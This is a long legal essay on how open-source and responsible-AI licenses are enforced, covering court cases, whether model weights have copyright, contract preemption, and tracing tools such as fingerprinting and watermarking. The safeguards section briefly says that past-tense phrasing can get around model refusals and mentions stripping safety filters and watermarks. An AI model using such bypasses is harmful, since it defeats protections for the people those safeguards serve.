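Copyright binds everyone, so someone who distributes a program outside the terms of its license infringes copyright even if they never read the license. A contract binds only the people who accepted it by signing, clicking a button or sometimes going ahead after clear notice of the terms. Contract remedies are also usually weaker. Courts often order copyright infringers to stop, and in the United States they can award statutory damages for each work the owner registered in time, without proof of loss. For a broken contract,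 a court normally awards the money the owner lost, which can seldom be calculated when the download was free.

### The model-train case

The leading US decision on open licenses came from a dispute over model train software. Robert Jacobsen ran a volunteer project whose program, DecoderPro, lets hobbyists program the chips that control their trains. He offered it free under the Artistic License, an open source license. Matthew Katzer's company sold a competing program that included parts of DecoderPro's files. The company left out the authors' names, the copyright notices, the reference to the license and any description of its changes.

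Jacobsen sued for infringement and asked for a preliminary injunction, which would have ordered Katzer to stop before the trial. The trial judge refused in 2007. The Artistic License let anyone copy and modify the files, so the judge called its scope "intentionally broad" and treated the duty to give credit as a separate promise. On that view, Katzer had permission to copy and had at most broken a contract.

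The appeal went to the Federal Circuit, which mainly hears patent cases, because Jacobsen was also disputing one of Katzer's patents. The court's decision in *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008) depended on the difference between a *condition*, which limits the permission itself, and a *covenant*, which is a promise made alongside it. The Artistic License allowed people to modify and distribute the files "provided that" they did certain things, and under California law those words usually create a condition. Anyone who distributes the files without meeting the condition has no license to do so and infringes the copyright.

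Katzer argued that copyright protects economic interests, and that Jacobsen had none because he charged nothing. The judges disagreed, reasoning that an open project gains users, reputation and free improvements from strangers, and that the credit line leads them to the project's website. They added that license terms like these might be meaningless without injunctions, because any calculation of damages would be speculative. Both sides had admitted at the hearing that there might be no way to calculate damages under a contract theory.

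Creative Commons' *THE "IP" Court Supports Enforceability of CC Licenses* (2008) welcomed the ruling because it meant people who use public licenses could seek injunctions for infringement. But the Federal Circuit sent Jacobsen's case back to the trial judge, who again refused an injunction in January 2009. Courts no longer presumed that infringement causes irreparable harm, and Jacobsen had not offered evidence of any specific harm.

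### The World of Warcraft case

In December 2010, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, limited the kinds of terms that owners can enforce through copyright. MDY sold Glider, a program that played the online game World of Warcraft while the player was away. The game's maker, Blizzard, prohibited such bots in its terms of use and argued that players who used Glider lost their permission to run the game. Running the game copies it into the computer's memory, so on Blizzard's theory these players infringed its copyright and MDY helped them do it.

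The judges rejected this theory. According to Proskauer's *Ninth Circuit Rules on License Conditions Versus Contract Covenants* (2011), they held that a user infringes only by exceeding the license in a way that involves one of the owner's exclusive rights, such as copying, adapting or distributing the work. Glider did not copy or alter the game's software. Terekhov's *MDY v. BLIZZARD* (2010) quotes the judges' warning, in a passage on computer memory, that Blizzard's argument would let software owners turn "any disfavored conduct" into infringement. Mondaq's *Appeals Court World of Warcraft Bots Do Not Infringe Video Game Developers* explains that a ban on distributing copies can be a condition, but a ban on harassing other players is only a covenant.

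### Source code and disinformation under the two rulings

The router manufacturer that sells GPL firmware without source code is in a weak position under both decisions. Version 2 of the GPL permits distribution of the compiled program "provided that" the distributor includes the source code or an offer to supply it, and the words "provided that" also mattered in Jacobsen's case. Distribution is also one of the copyright owner's exclusive rights.

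A comment on Princeton CITP's *Ninth Circuit Ruling in MDY v. Blizzard*, apparently from a reader, raised the concern that a judge might still treat the source-code duty as a covenant. This has some basis, because failing to publish source code is not itself infringement. But the manufacturer needs permission for the sale, and the Federal Circuit had accepted comparable duties, such as describing one's changes, as conditions on the right to distribute.

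A ban on disinformation is much harder to enforce through copyright. Suppose a campaign group runs a model licensed under OpenRAIL-M on its own computers to write false news stories about an opponent. Attachment A of the license begins with "You agree not to use the Model", which sounds like a promise. Rewriting the clause as a condition wouldn't help, because copyright doesn't give a model's owner any exclusive right over disinformation. The group does copy the weights into memory each time it runs the model, but Blizzard made the same argument about copying and the Ninth Circuit rejected it. A court that follows the Ninth Circuit would probably find a breach of contract but no infringement.

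The result could change if the group retrained the model on propaganda or passed it on to allies. Copyright gives an owner exclusive rights to adapt and distribute a work, so the owner can refuse permission to do either for a particular purpose. For the same reason, the pass-down clause has a firmer basis in copyright than the use restrictions it is meant to pass on. All this assumes that copyright protects the weights.

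### Who wrote the weights

Peter Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, argue in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) that model weights probably don't have the legal rights a license relies on. They conclude that AI developers may have nothing to license, and that contract law and the other available statutes only partly substitute for those rights.

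US copyright requires a human author. In guidance from March 2023, the US Copyright Office compared a prompt to instructions that a client gives a commissioned artist. If a person asks a model for a poem in the style of Shakespeare, the software determines the rhymes and the wording, so the person is not the author. Henderson and Lemley apply the same reasoning to training. Developers choose the data and the method, but an automatic process sets each of the billions of numbers. They also consider weights functional, in effect a procedure for turning inputs into outputs, and the Copyright Act excludes any "procedure, process, system, method of operation" from protection.

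Compiled software is the best counterexample. It is also a long string of numbers that no human wrote directly and exists to make a machine do something, yet in 1983 a federal appeals court held that copying it is infringement. Henderson and Lemley answer that a compiler translates code that a programmer wrote, whereas training doesn't translate anybody's text. That difference weakens the comparison but doesn't defeat it. A development team makes far more decisions than someone who types a prompt, and it tests and corrects the model for months. A court might find enough authorship in those decisions to support copyright, especially for a small model that an artist trained on their own drawings.

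A developer might instead claim copyright in the selection of the training data. The Copyright Office registered a graphic novel on this basis, protecting the arrangement of its AI-generated images but not the images themselves. But collecting whatever is on the internet involves little creative selection, and a right in the selection would not automatically extend to a model trained on it. The software that runs the model is very likely copyrighted, but users can usually load the same weights with a different program.

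Developers have even weaker rights in their models' outputs. OpenAI and Anthropic assign whatever rights they have in outputs to their users, and Google claimed no rights in Gemma's outputs. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Copyright Law Shifts With Rulings and Settlements* that the US Supreme Court declined to hear *Thaler v. Perlmutter* in March 2026. This left in place a ruling against Stephen Thaler, who had tried to register a picture listing his machine as its only author. A refusal to hear a case sets no precedent, and Thaler's case was not about weights or about pictures that a person had helped to make. A user who heavily reworks an output can own copyright in the result, but this gives the developer no control.

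### What Getty v. Stability AI decided

An English court has examined what weights contain, but not who owns them. Getty Images, a photo agency, sued Stability AI over Stable Diffusion, which was trained partly on Getty's photographs. By the end of the trial, Getty had dropped its copyright claim about training because it could not connect the training to the UK, according to SCL's *High Court issues eagerly-awaited judgment in Getty v Stability AI case*. It had also dropped its copyright claim about the model's outputs after Stability AI blocked the relevant prompts. Its claim under the UK's database right ended with the training claim, so the court never ruled on it.

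The remaining copyright claim was that Stability AI had imported an "infringing copy" into the UK. In the High Court's *Getty Images -v- Stability AI* (2025), Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that an article can be intangible and that offering weights for download in the UK counts as importing them, as Paul, Weiss' *Getty Images v Stability AI* explains. But she held that the weights were not an infringing copy, because they did not store any of the photographs. Getty had not argued that they did. According to William Fry's *Getty Images v Stability AI*, Getty argued that making the weights would have infringed its copyright if done in the UK. The judge called this "entirely misconceived" (quoted in Wiggin, 2025) and described the weights as purely the product of learned patterns and features. Getty did win some trademark claims over its watermarks in generated images.

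The court didn't decide whether Stability AI has copyright in the weights, so the judgment neither confirms nor refutes Henderson and Lemley. But it weakens one possible basis for such a copyright. A developer who owns the training data could have argued that the weights contain a copy of it, so anyone who copies the weights also copies the data. In England, the ruling also makes it harder for a museum that publishes photographs under BY-SA to insist that a model trained on them carry the same license.

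German law may differ. A week after the English judgment, a Munich court found that OpenAI's models did contain copies of song lyrics they had memorized. Where courts take that view, a developer could train a model to memorize a text the developer owns. Henderson and Lemley mention this tactic but doubt that AI companies would try it, since authors who sue those companies also argue that models contain copies. The Court of Appeal was due to hear Getty's appeal in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*.

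### Contracts over material without copyright

If weights have no copyright, a developer can still argue that users agreed to the license as a contract. By late 2024, people who downloaded Llama or Stable Diffusion from the official pages had to accept the terms first, and US courts usually enforce such agreements. Henderson and Lemley's main objection is *preemption*. Contract law is state law, and the federal Copyright Act overrides state-law claims that amount to the same thing as copyright. Preemption can apply even to material that copyright doesn't protect, because Congress deliberately left facts and ideas free to use, and private contracts could otherwise restrict them.

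US appeals courts disagree about how far this goes. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a man bought a CD-ROM of telephone listings whose license forbade commercial use, then sold access to the listings online. The Seventh Circuit assumed that the listings had no copyright but enforced the license anyway, reasoning that a contract, unlike copyright, restricts only the parties to it. In 2003, the Federal Circuit similarly upheld a license that banned reverse engineering of a program. These cases are the best reply to Henderson and Lemley, because a model's weights would be in much the same position as the telephone listings.

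The Second Circuit, in New York, decided differently in 2022. The website Genius, which publishes song lyrics but doesn't own them, accused Google of breaching its terms of service by displaying Genius's transcriptions. The court blocked the contract claim because it held that Genius was trying to control copying, which is a matter for copyright law.

A California trial judge, William Alsup, went further in May 2024. The social network X had sued Bright Data, a company that collected and sold public posts. X didn't own the posts, and Alsup wrote that it wanted to create "its own private copyright system". Enforcing X's terms would have taken away the public's right of fair use and removed free material from circulation. He relied on *conflict preemption*, which blocks a state-law claim that would obstruct the purposes of the federal law. The Seventh Circuit had not discussed conflict preemption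 in the telephone case, so courts that follow *ProCD* could still adopt Alsup's approach.

Henderson and Lemley think preemption most threatens clauses that forbid training competing models on a model's outputs. These clauses closely resemble Genius's terms. Henderson and Lemley are less sure that preemption threatens behavioral-use clauses. A ban on impersonating people protects privacy, and a ban on malicious code protects public safety. Judges may accept such a purpose as the "extra element" that distinguishes a contract claim from a copyright claim. Alsup himself said that privacy laws should survive preemption. Henderson and Lemley imagine a group that feeds social media posts into ChatGPT and publishes the replies as disinformation. OpenAI could argue that it objected to the deception, not the copying, and might well win.

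A license term may therefore be stronger under copyright than under contract, or the reverse. A ban on disinformation is too remote from copying to count as a copyright condition, but for that reason it may survive preemption as a contract term. A pass-down clause is closely tied to copying and distribution, so it works well if copyright protects the weights but may be preempted if it doesn't. A developer without copyright could hold the first user to the ban but might be unable to make that user pass it on.

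Another possible reply is that weights fall outside the preemption rule. In 2004 the Eleventh Circuit, which covers Florida and neighboring states, allowed a state-law claim over ideas because copyright never covers ideas. Copyright doesn't cover methods of operation either, so a developer could make the same argument if weights are only a method of operation. Henderson and Lemley think the 2004 decision was a mistake and hope other courts will ignore it. They also suspect that AI companies will hesitate to test these arguments in court, because the companies collect training data from websites whose own terms may forbid it. A developer that persuaded a judge to enforce its terms would be helping those websites enforce theirs.

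Preemption is a US doctrine. In the European Union, the Court of Justice held in 2015 that Ryanair could use its website's terms to restrict the reuse of its flight data even if neither copyright nor the database right protected the data. A user in Europe who clicked "accept" would find it harder to escape a use restriction by arguing preemption.

### Locks, secrets and databases

Developers have a few other laws to try, including the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which forbids bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works. But downloading openly published weights doesn't bypass a lock. Many models are trained to refuse harmful requests, and users can sometimes get around a refusal by putting the request in the past tense. The Copyright Office concluded in 2024 that getting around such safeguards is not circumvention under the act.

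The World of Warcraft judgment helps developers more on this point. Proskauer's *Ninth Circuit Says DMCA Anticircumvention Provision Gives New Access Prevention Right* (2011) explains that the Ninth Circuit gave copyright owners a right against people who break access controls, even if no infringement follows. In an earlier case about garage door openers, the Federal Circuit had required a connection to infringement. Under the Ninth Circuit's rule, a developer who encrypts weights and gives the key only to approved researchers could sue an outsider who breaks the encryption, without proving why the outsider wanted the model. But the encryption must protect a copyrighted work, so the claim still depends on whether weights have copyright.

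Companies once used the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, against people who merely violated a website's terms. In 2021, the Supreme Court held in *Van Buren v. United States* that people with lawful access don't violate the act by using that access for a forbidden purpose. The act still covers someone who breaks into a developer's server to steal unpublished weights, but it hardly fits a user who removes the safety filter from a publicly released model. Some scholars have argued that removing safeguards could count as unauthorized access to the model's hidden abilities, but Henderson and Lemley consider that a stretch.

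Trade secret law also works without copyright, and it is probably the strongest protection for models available only through hosted access. If an employee leaks the weights, the company can sue the employee and people who knowingly acquire the stolen files. But the weights must be secret, so a developer who publishes them loses this protection. The law also allows reverse engineering, which may include learning about a model from its answers.

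The European database right is another candidate, since it binds everyone and does not require creativity. A company that invests heavily in obtaining, checking or presenting the contents of a database can stop others from extracting a substantial part. This could protect a carefully assembled training dataset. Weights are a poor fit, because the law defines a database as a collection of independent items that people can access individually, and a single weight means nothing without the others. The Court of Justice also held in 2004, in a case about horse-racing lists, that money spent on creating data does not count as investment in obtaining it. Training creates the weights, so what developers spend on it may not qualify. The right also belongs only to makers based in the EU, which is a further problem for American companies.

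### People who never agreed

Even an enforceable contract doesn't bind people who never agreed to it. Suppose a ChatGPT user posts a thousand answers online, and a rival company with no OpenAI account trains a model on them. The rival hasn't promised OpenAI anything. The user probably didn't breach the contract either, because OpenAI's terms generally let people share outputs. If the user and the rival planned this together, OpenAI could accuse the rival of helping to break the contract.

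US courts have occasionally enforced terms that are attached to a particular object or copy of a program and bind each new owner. Henderson and Lemley doubt that this will help AI developers, because generated text doesn't come with terms attached and the developer claims no property in it. A *third-party beneficiary* is someone who did not sign a contract but may enforce it because it was meant to benefit them. The Software Freedom Conservancy claims to be one in its case against Vizio. The doctrine can let more people sue, but it doesn't bind anyone who never accepted the contract.

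The same gap affects copied weights. Suppose a developer in California publishes an image model under OpenRAIL-M, on a page where visitors must click "accept". A user downloads it and uploads a copy to another site without the license. A stranger downloads that copy without seeing any terms. She uses it to make a fake photograph of a mayor taking a bribe and publishes the photograph to ruin the mayor's career, which the license's Attachment A forbids.

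If copyright protects the weights, the stranger needed permission to download them, because downloading makes a copy. It doesn't matter that she never clicked to accept a license or that she believed the file was free to use. But the infringement is the download, not the fake photograph, so she would have infringed even if she had only made birthday cards.

She could answer that the developer offered OpenRAIL-M to the public and that she is entitled to rely on it. If so, the download was lawful, and under the Ninth Circuit's rule the forbidden use was not an infringement. But she can hardly claim the benefit of the license while denying that she accepted its terms. The developer could then sue her for breach of contract, although a court might find it hard to calculate the developer's loss.

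If the weights have no copyright, she needed no permission to copy them and has no reason to invoke the license. A rule like the GPL's, which treats distribution as acceptance, has no force when anyone may copy without permission. There is also no contract if she neither clicked to accept the terms nor saw a notice of them. A visible notice on the second site might change this if she knew about the terms before she downloaded the file.

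| Do the weights have copyright? | The stranger's position | Copyright claim | Contract claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | She has no license | Yes, for the download, whatever she makes with the model | No |
| Yes | She relies on OpenRAIL-M | Probably not, under the Ninth Circuit's rule | Yes, unless preempted, but with little to recover |
| No | She saw the terms and went ahead | No | Possible, unless preempted |
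| No | She never saw the terms | No | No |

The other laws don't help the developer against the downloader either, since the file was public and she didn't bypass a technical lock or steal a trade secret. The developer does have a claim against the user who clicked "accept" and then uploaded the copy without the use restrictions. But a court may treat the pass-down clause as preempted, and the developer lost no sales because of the upload.

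The developer's case would be much simpler if the re-uploaded file had been a GPL program and the stranger had sold modified copies without the source code. Copyright covers code written by programmers and gives its owner the exclusive right to sell copies, so the stranger would be infringing even if she had never seen the license. The mayor can sue her for defamation over the fake photograph in every row of the table, because that claim doesn't depend on the license.

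## Who detects and punishes violations

A license owner with a good legal claim still has to discover the violation, find out who committed it, win a lawsuit or settlement, and collect. Anyone tempted to ignore a license can estimate how likely the owner is to complete all four steps. The threat of a penalty deters this person only if the expected penalty is larger than the gain:

d × i × s × c × F > G

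G is the gain and F is the penalty. The other letters are the probabilities of detection (d), identification (i), a successful claim (s) and collection (c), each given that the earlier steps succeeded.

The chance of a penalty shrinks quickly when enforcement takes several uncertain steps. Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of violations are detected, the violator is identified in 50% of those cases, a claim succeeds in 30% of those, and the penalty is collected in 50% of those. The chance that a violator pays is then 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.5, or 0.75%, so a $1 million penalty deters only people who would gain less than $7,500. Certain collection would double that threshold to $15,000, while certain detection would raise it to $75,000.

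In this example, once the owner has found and identified the violator, a lawsuit is worth 0.3 × 0.5 × $1 million, or $150,000. If suing would cost $200,000, an owner who cares only about money won't sue, and a violator who knows this has no reason to fear a lawsuit. The model leaves out reputation and conscience, which lead many people to comply without any penalty.

### Programmers who took devices apart

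Almost no GPL cases went to court in the license's first 15 years. Eben Moglen, the Free Software Foundation's lawyer, wrote in 2001 that he dealt with violations dozens of times a year and had never needed to go to court. He quietly asked companies to comply, and they did.

Harald Welte, a German programmer, took a more public approach. He had helped write netfilter, the part of Linux that filters network traffic, and found it in routers sold without source code. In 2004 he started gpl-violations.org, which collected tips about suspicious products. Welte bought the devices, extracted their firmware, looked for traces of his own code and sent the sellers warning letters. That April a Munich court issued a preliminary injunction against the router company Sitecom. In 2006 a Frankfurt court made D-Link's German subsidiary reimburse him for the test purchase, the technical analysis and his legal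 costs. By then the project had reported completing 100 cases without losing any.

German procedure helped him because courts there can grant an injunction within days. A manufacturer with a warehouse full of routers loses far more from a sales ban than from publishing source code.

The first American lawsuits in 2007 concerned BusyBox, a compact set of standard commands that manufacturers put into many small devices. Two of its developers sued Monsoon Multimedia, which settled within weeks. Monsoon agreed to publish the source code, appoint a compliance officer, notify its customers and pay an undisclosed sum, according to FOSS Force's *Judge Signals Win for Software Freedom Conservancy in Vizio GPL Case* (2025). Xterasys and Verizon also settled.

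In December 2009 the Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that supports free software projects, sued 14 electronics companies over BusyBox. According to Linux Today's *The GPL Wins Again*, 13 of them settled or entered productive talks. The fourteenth, the television maker Westinghouse Digital Electronics, stopped defending itself and lost by default in 2010. The court awarded $90,000 in damages and nearly $50,000 in costs, and ordered the company to hand over its infringing televisions. But Westinghouse was already winding up its business and had little left to pay the judgment.

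A claim can also fail because of who brings it. Christoph Hellwig, a Linux developer, sued the software company VMware in Hamburg with the Conservancy's support. The court dismissed his case in 2016 because he hadn't shown precisely which parts of VMware's product contained code he owned. Thousands of people have written parts of Linux, and each can normally sue only over their own contribution.

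This record suggests much better odds than those in the invented example, at least after detection. The brand on the box identifies the seller, most claims that became public ended in the developers' favor, and most defendants could pay. Suppose the chance of identifying the violator is 95%, of winning the claim 80%, and of collecting the money 90%. The 80% may be too high, because enforcers pick their strongest cases. Nobody knows the detection rate, because unnoticed violations can't be counted. If it is 10%, the chance of a penalty is about 7%, and a potential award of $140,000, like the one against Westinghouse, deters only violations that gain the seller less than roughly $10,000. A sales ban that would cost $5 million deters violations that gain up to about $340,000, which is probably more than most manufacturers save by not preparing a source archive.

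### Compliance before money

In 2015, the Conservancy and the Free Software Foundation published principles for GPL enforcement that put compliance ahead of money and treat lawsuits as a last resort. This has long been the usual practice, and the National Law Review notes that open source disputes seldom reach court because advocacy groups tend to work them out with the companies.

This policy is a weak deterrent. If a company that gets caught only has to do what it should have done at the start, it loses nothing by waiting for a letter. The policy makes more sense if most violations are mistakes. A television brand often gets its firmware from a chip supplier and may not know what the firmware contains, and its engineers will cooperate sooner if they expect help rather than a demand for money. If companies feared that a missing file could ruin them, they would also avoid GPL software, leaving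 fewer improvements to share.

Patrick McHardy, who once led netfilter's core team, used the same license to make money. He sent warning letters to dozens of companies in Germany, often over small errors, and asked them to sign a declaration promising a fixed payment for any further violation, a routine request in German copyright disputes. Later he would find another violation, perhaps in a different product, and claim the payment. A manufacturer with many devices and suppliers could hardly avoid a second mistake, and because it had already agreed to the payment, McHardy didn't have to prove any loss.

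Netfilter's developers suspended McHardy from the core team in 2016 and endorsed the compliance-first principles. In 2018 he withdrew a case against the manufacturer Geniatech after appeal judges in Cologne expressed doubts about it. Under a 2022 court settlement, a majority of the active core team must approve enforcement over netfilter code.

Other Linux developers tried to soften version 2's rule that any breach immediately ends the violator's rights, which had made companies so vulnerable. In October 2017 a large group of kernel developers promised to apply version 3's rule to their own code instead. Under that rule, a first-time violator who corrects the problem within 30 days of a notice keeps the license permanently. Rights also return permanently if a violator stops and no owner complains within 60 days. Red Hat, IBM, Google and Facebook made the same promise for their GPL code that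 November, and dozens of companies followed.

These commitments bind only the people and companies that made them, so McHardy could have ignored them. They also reduce the penalty for a first offense to almost nothing. The developers accepted less deterrence to make Linux legally safer to use.

### Old Creative Commons licenses

Photographers and their agents found a similar opportunity to demand money under Creative Commons licenses older than version 4.0. Any breach ends such a license, and correcting the mistake doesn't restore it. A blogger who names the photographer but forgets to link to the license loses permission to use the picture. If the photographer registered the picture in time, US statutory damages run from $750 to $30,000, so paying a demand for several hundred dollars looks cheaper than risking a lawsuit.

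All four chances in the model are high here. Software searches the web for copies of a picture, the website usually identifies its owner, anyone can see that the link is missing, and most small publishers would rather pay than hire a lawyer. So enforcement is most effective against people who made a trivial mistake in public. The media scholar Daxton Stewart described the resulting lawsuits in *Rise of the Copyleft Trolls* (2021).

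Creative Commons had already added the 30-day correction period to version 4.0, but it couldn't change the licenses on older pictures. It later published enforcement principles, under which owners may ask for money but shouldn't make a business of it. Creative Commons only wrote the licenses, so it couldn't punish owners who enforced them too harshly, but Flickr could. The platform warned photographers that it could remove their accounts if they refused to let people who had reused a picture in good faith correct an error.

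### The Vizio televisions

In March 2018 an employee of the Software Freedom Conservancy bought a Vizio smart television that ran Linux and other GPL programs, and found no source code in the box. When the Conservancy wrote to Vizio that August, the company promised the complete code by the end of the year. PPC Land, a marketing news site, gives the fullest account of what followed. Vizio sent six versions of the code, and the Conservancy answered each with a detailed report. The Conservancy alleged in its complaint that none would fully compile, meaning nobody could turn them into a working program. In January 2020 a Vizio representative wrote that the company's chip supplier might soon have more. Vizio did not answer six further messages from the Conservancy.

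The Conservancy bought three more models in July 2021, found no source code with them either, and sued on 19 October. It had needed to do little more than open a box to detect the violation and identify who was responsible, but had then spent three and a half years asking for the source code.

The Conservancy sued as a customer rather than as a copyright holder. It argues that buyers are third-party beneficiaries of the GPL, because Vizio accepted the license from Linux's programmers and the license is partly meant to get source code to whoever receives the program. It asked for "no financial compensation", only an order that Vizio deliver the code. This avoids Hellwig's problem, because a buyer has to prove the purchase rather than identify which lines of code they wrote.

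Vizio replied that the GPL is purely a copyright license, which only copyright owners can enforce. The Free Software Foundation had publicly taken the same view, and so had Bradley Kühn of the Conservancy itself. The Foundation's executive director, Zoe Kooyman, has since backed the lawsuit and said that users should be free to enforce their right to source code. Vizio also moved the case to federal court and argued that copyright law preempts the contract claim.

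In May 2022, federal judge Josephine Staton sent the case back to California's courts, as LWN reported in *SFC v. Vizio remanded back to California state courts*. She reasoned that copyright law gives nobody a right to receive source code, so the GPL's promise adds something that copyright doesn't cover. She also described the source-code duty as a covenant, not a condition. That helps customers but could hurt programmers, because if other judges agree with her, an owner like Welte might have only a contract claim in the United States, without copyright's stronger remedies. Her ruling settled only which court should hear the dispute, and the state court was free to disagree with her reasoning.

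Judge Sandy Leal of the state court reached the same conclusion on preemption in December 2023, according to DLA Piper's *SFC v. Vizio survives motion for summary judgment on third-party beneficiary issue* (2024). She left open whether buyers are third-party beneficiaries. To enforce a contract in California, outsiders must show that it would benefit them, that providing this benefit was a motivating purpose of the parties, and that letting them sue fits the contract's aims and the parties' reasonable expectations. Leal noted that the GPL has no wording that excludes such claims.

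The Conservancy later added a simpler argument. Vizio's televisions display a notice offering source code on request, though users can reach it only after connecting the television to the internet and accepting Vizio's data-collection terms. A Conservancy employee had asked for the code through customer support, and the Conservancy argues that this exchange formed a direct contract with Vizio. Vizio (2025) objected that the Conservancy was trying to change its whole theory shortly before trial. Software Freedom Conservancy's *Judge Issues Tentative Ruling in Favor of SFC* (2025) announced that Leal had tentatively ruled on 4 December 2025 that Vizio owed the code. A tentative ruling shows lawyers which way a judge is leaning before they argue the point, and this one didn't become final. In February 2026 Leal sent both arguments to a jury because the evidence conflicted on who had asked for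 the code and when, and on what the license was meant to cover. Baker Botts' *When Consumers Enforce Open Source* (2026) adds that the Conservancy may struggle to prove harm, although the court could still order Vizio to hand over the code.

Vizio won a ruling on a separate question on 23 December 2025. Version 2 of the GPL defines source code to include "the scripts used to control compilation and installation". Vizio asked Judge Leal to rule that it didn't have to supply what people would need to reinstall modified software on the same television and keep the set working properly. Leal agreed in Orange County Superior Court's *Minute Order* (2025). She read the license as requiring code that people can obtain, revise and use "in other applications", and found no basis for an implied duty to keep the devices working.

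Software Freedom Conservancy called the ruling irrelevant because it had never claimed that a television must keep working after its owner modifies the software. But during the lawsuit it had written that a skilled person should be able to install the compiled program on the same device with "all features of the original program" intact, and Judge Leal found that this could reasonably include the duty Vizio disputed. heise online's *TV Software* reports that the parties also disagree about what they had asked the court to decide. The Conservancy still insists on receiving the installation scripts. If other judges follow Leal, a manufacturer can publish its code and still lock the television against modified versions. Version 3 of the GPL forbids this for many consumer products, but Linux remains under version 2.

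The trial date has moved repeatedly. According to Orange County Superior Court's *Minute Order* (2024), a settlement conference failed in June 2024, and the parties then gave up a July trial date to try private mediation. Dates in October 2025 and January 2026 also passed without a trial. Kühn (2026) wrote in *Some Unfortunate Delays in our Struggle for Copyleft Justice* that the judge removed the January trial from the calendar about an hour before a preparatory hearing. The next trial date was 10 August 2026.

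It is unclear whether the August trial took place. In early December, the Software Freedom Conservancy (2026) case page still listed the lawsuit as ongoing, with a trial in "late 2026" and no verdict. The page gave 27 February as its last update, so the entry may reflect another postponement or may be out of date. Even if the trial was held on schedule, there might have been no decision by December, because the Conservancy expected to wait three to six months for a ruling.

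Vizio has therefore been able to delay for eight years over a violation that anyone could find by opening the box. The expected penalty is also modest. If the Conservancy wins, Vizio must hand over code it should have supplied in 2018 and will have paid its lawyers. The company earned nearly $300 million in gross profit from advertising and data in 2022, compared with $15 million from selling devices. The Conservancy depends on donations. One summer fundraiser brought in $250,007, part of which will pay for its first full-time litigator.

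A victory would matter more because of how many people could sue. If a million households own a television and each has a one-in-a-million chance of suing, the chance that at least one will is 63%. Most buyers would never pay a lawyer to obtain source code, but a manufacturer couldn't protect itself by staying on good terms with a few programmers. LG, Samsung and Roku also build their television software on Linux, and Torque News suggests that carmakers could face the same demands over dashboard systems.

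### No lawsuits over behavioral-use clauses

Henderson and Lemley knew of no AI developer that had sued for damages or an injunction over its model license by December 2024, and no such lawsuit appears to have followed in the two years since. The closest thing to enforcement came in March 2023, when Meta sent copyright takedown notices to sites that helped people download its first Llama model. Meta had given the model to approved researchers, and somebody leaked the weights. A takedown notice costs almost nothing and doesn't require a judge, but copies had already spread through file-sharing networks.

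Four years without a lawsuit over a RAIL license is weaker evidence of non-enforcement than it seems. The GPL went 18 years without a lawsuit in the United States, and Moglen was enforcing it privately for much of that time. RAIL licensors may also have sent letters that never became public, but they face larger obstacles than GPL enforcers at every step.

Suppose the employee uses an OpenRAIL model at home to make humiliating pictures of a neighbor. There might be a 5% chance that anyone connects the pictures with a license violation, a 20% chance of tracing them to the employee, a 10% chance that a claim succeeds and a 50% chance of collecting. The claim is doubtful partly because it is unsettled whether copyright covers model weights. Multiplied together, these guesses give a 0.05% chance that the employee pays, so a $1 million penalty would deter only someone who values the pictures at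 less than $500. A penalty that large is also unrealistic, because the developer gave the model away and lost nothing. If a court awarded $1,000, the expected penalty would be 50 cents.

Breaches of the pass-down clause are much easier to find, and the model's page shows which account posted the model. Owners have still tolerated tens of thousands of apparent breaches, so detection can't be the only problem.

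The owners also have little to gain. A programmer who wins a GPL case receives source code, which may include useful improvements, while a developer who wins a case over disinformation receives nothing, and most of the benefit goes to strangers. The developer would also risk a ruling that copyright doesn't protect model weights, which would weaken every other license on its models. A charity could accept the risk of suing for the public good, as the Conservancy has with the GPL, but no comparable organization has taken up behavioral-use clauses.

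The Vizio case suggests that victims might also be able to enforce a license. If a television buyer can enforce the GPL, the neighbor in the pictures might claim to be a third-party beneficiary of the ban on harassment. She would benefit from the ban, and its purpose is to protect people like her. But the developer and the employee may not have expected strangers to sue under their license, and a court would first have to find that the employee had accepted it. A lawsuit under ordinary privacy or harassment law would usually be easier. Drafters could remove the doubt about what the parties expected by giving victims an explicit right to enforce the clause.

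### Tools for tracing a model

In their 2025 paper, McDuff and colleagues call tools for tracking compliance with behavioral-use clauses "severely lacking". They group the methods that work for open source software into automated code scanning, manual review and community reports. A scanner can find RAIL-licensed code in a product, but it can't detect whether the product's users are harassing anyone. The researchers also point out that large companies may be able to track how people use their models, while the academics and small teams who wrote many of the custom RAIL licenses probably can't.

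The researchers propose public channels for complaints, modeled on forums such as the Open Source Stack Exchange, where programmers already discuss license problems. A complaint channel would raise the chance of detecting misuse that victims can see. Somebody would still have to investigate the complaints, and the proposal does not specify who.

They also mention *fingerprinting*, a way to show that a suspect model derives from a known one. In one method, the developer trains its model to give an odd, fixed reply to a secret prompt. If a competitor's chatbot gives the same reply, it probably contains the same weights. The developer can run this test without seeing the chatbot's weights.

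In 2024, users noticed that Llama3-V, a model from a small team at Stanford that answers questions about images, resembled MiniCPM, a model from Tsinghua University and the company ModelBest. The Chinese developers had trained MiniCPM to read ancient characters on bamboo strips, using scans they had never published. Llama3-V could read the characters too and made the same mistakes, so the training accidentally revealed the copying. Two of the Stanford developers apologized, and the team withdrew the model.

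That method worked because the copied model was public and its makers were known. Fingerprinting can show which model a service runs, but not whether a customer uses it for fraud. Everyone who downloads the same weights gets the same fingerprint, so it can't identify an individual user. A developer who approves each download could give every recipient a slightly different copy and trace a leak to its source. Further training may erase these differences, though, and recipients may be able to find them by comparing copies.

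*Watermarking* marks a model's output. A language model chooses each word partly at random, and a developer can replace the random numbers used for this with a sequence generated from a secret key. The text reads normally, but someone with the key can test whether the word choices follow the sequence. McDuff and colleagues cite "distortion-free" methods, which leave the overall probability of each word unchanged. A watermark in the pictures of the neighbor could show that they came from a model whose license bans harassment.

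But a watermark added at this stage depends on software that an open-weight model's user controls. The original Stable Diffusion code put an invisible watermark into every picture, and people could disable it by removing a line. Developers can try to build the watermark into the weights, where it is harder to remove, but determined users can retrain the model or edit its output. Watermarks thus tend to catch people who didn't know or care about them, and people with something to hide are the most likely to look for them.

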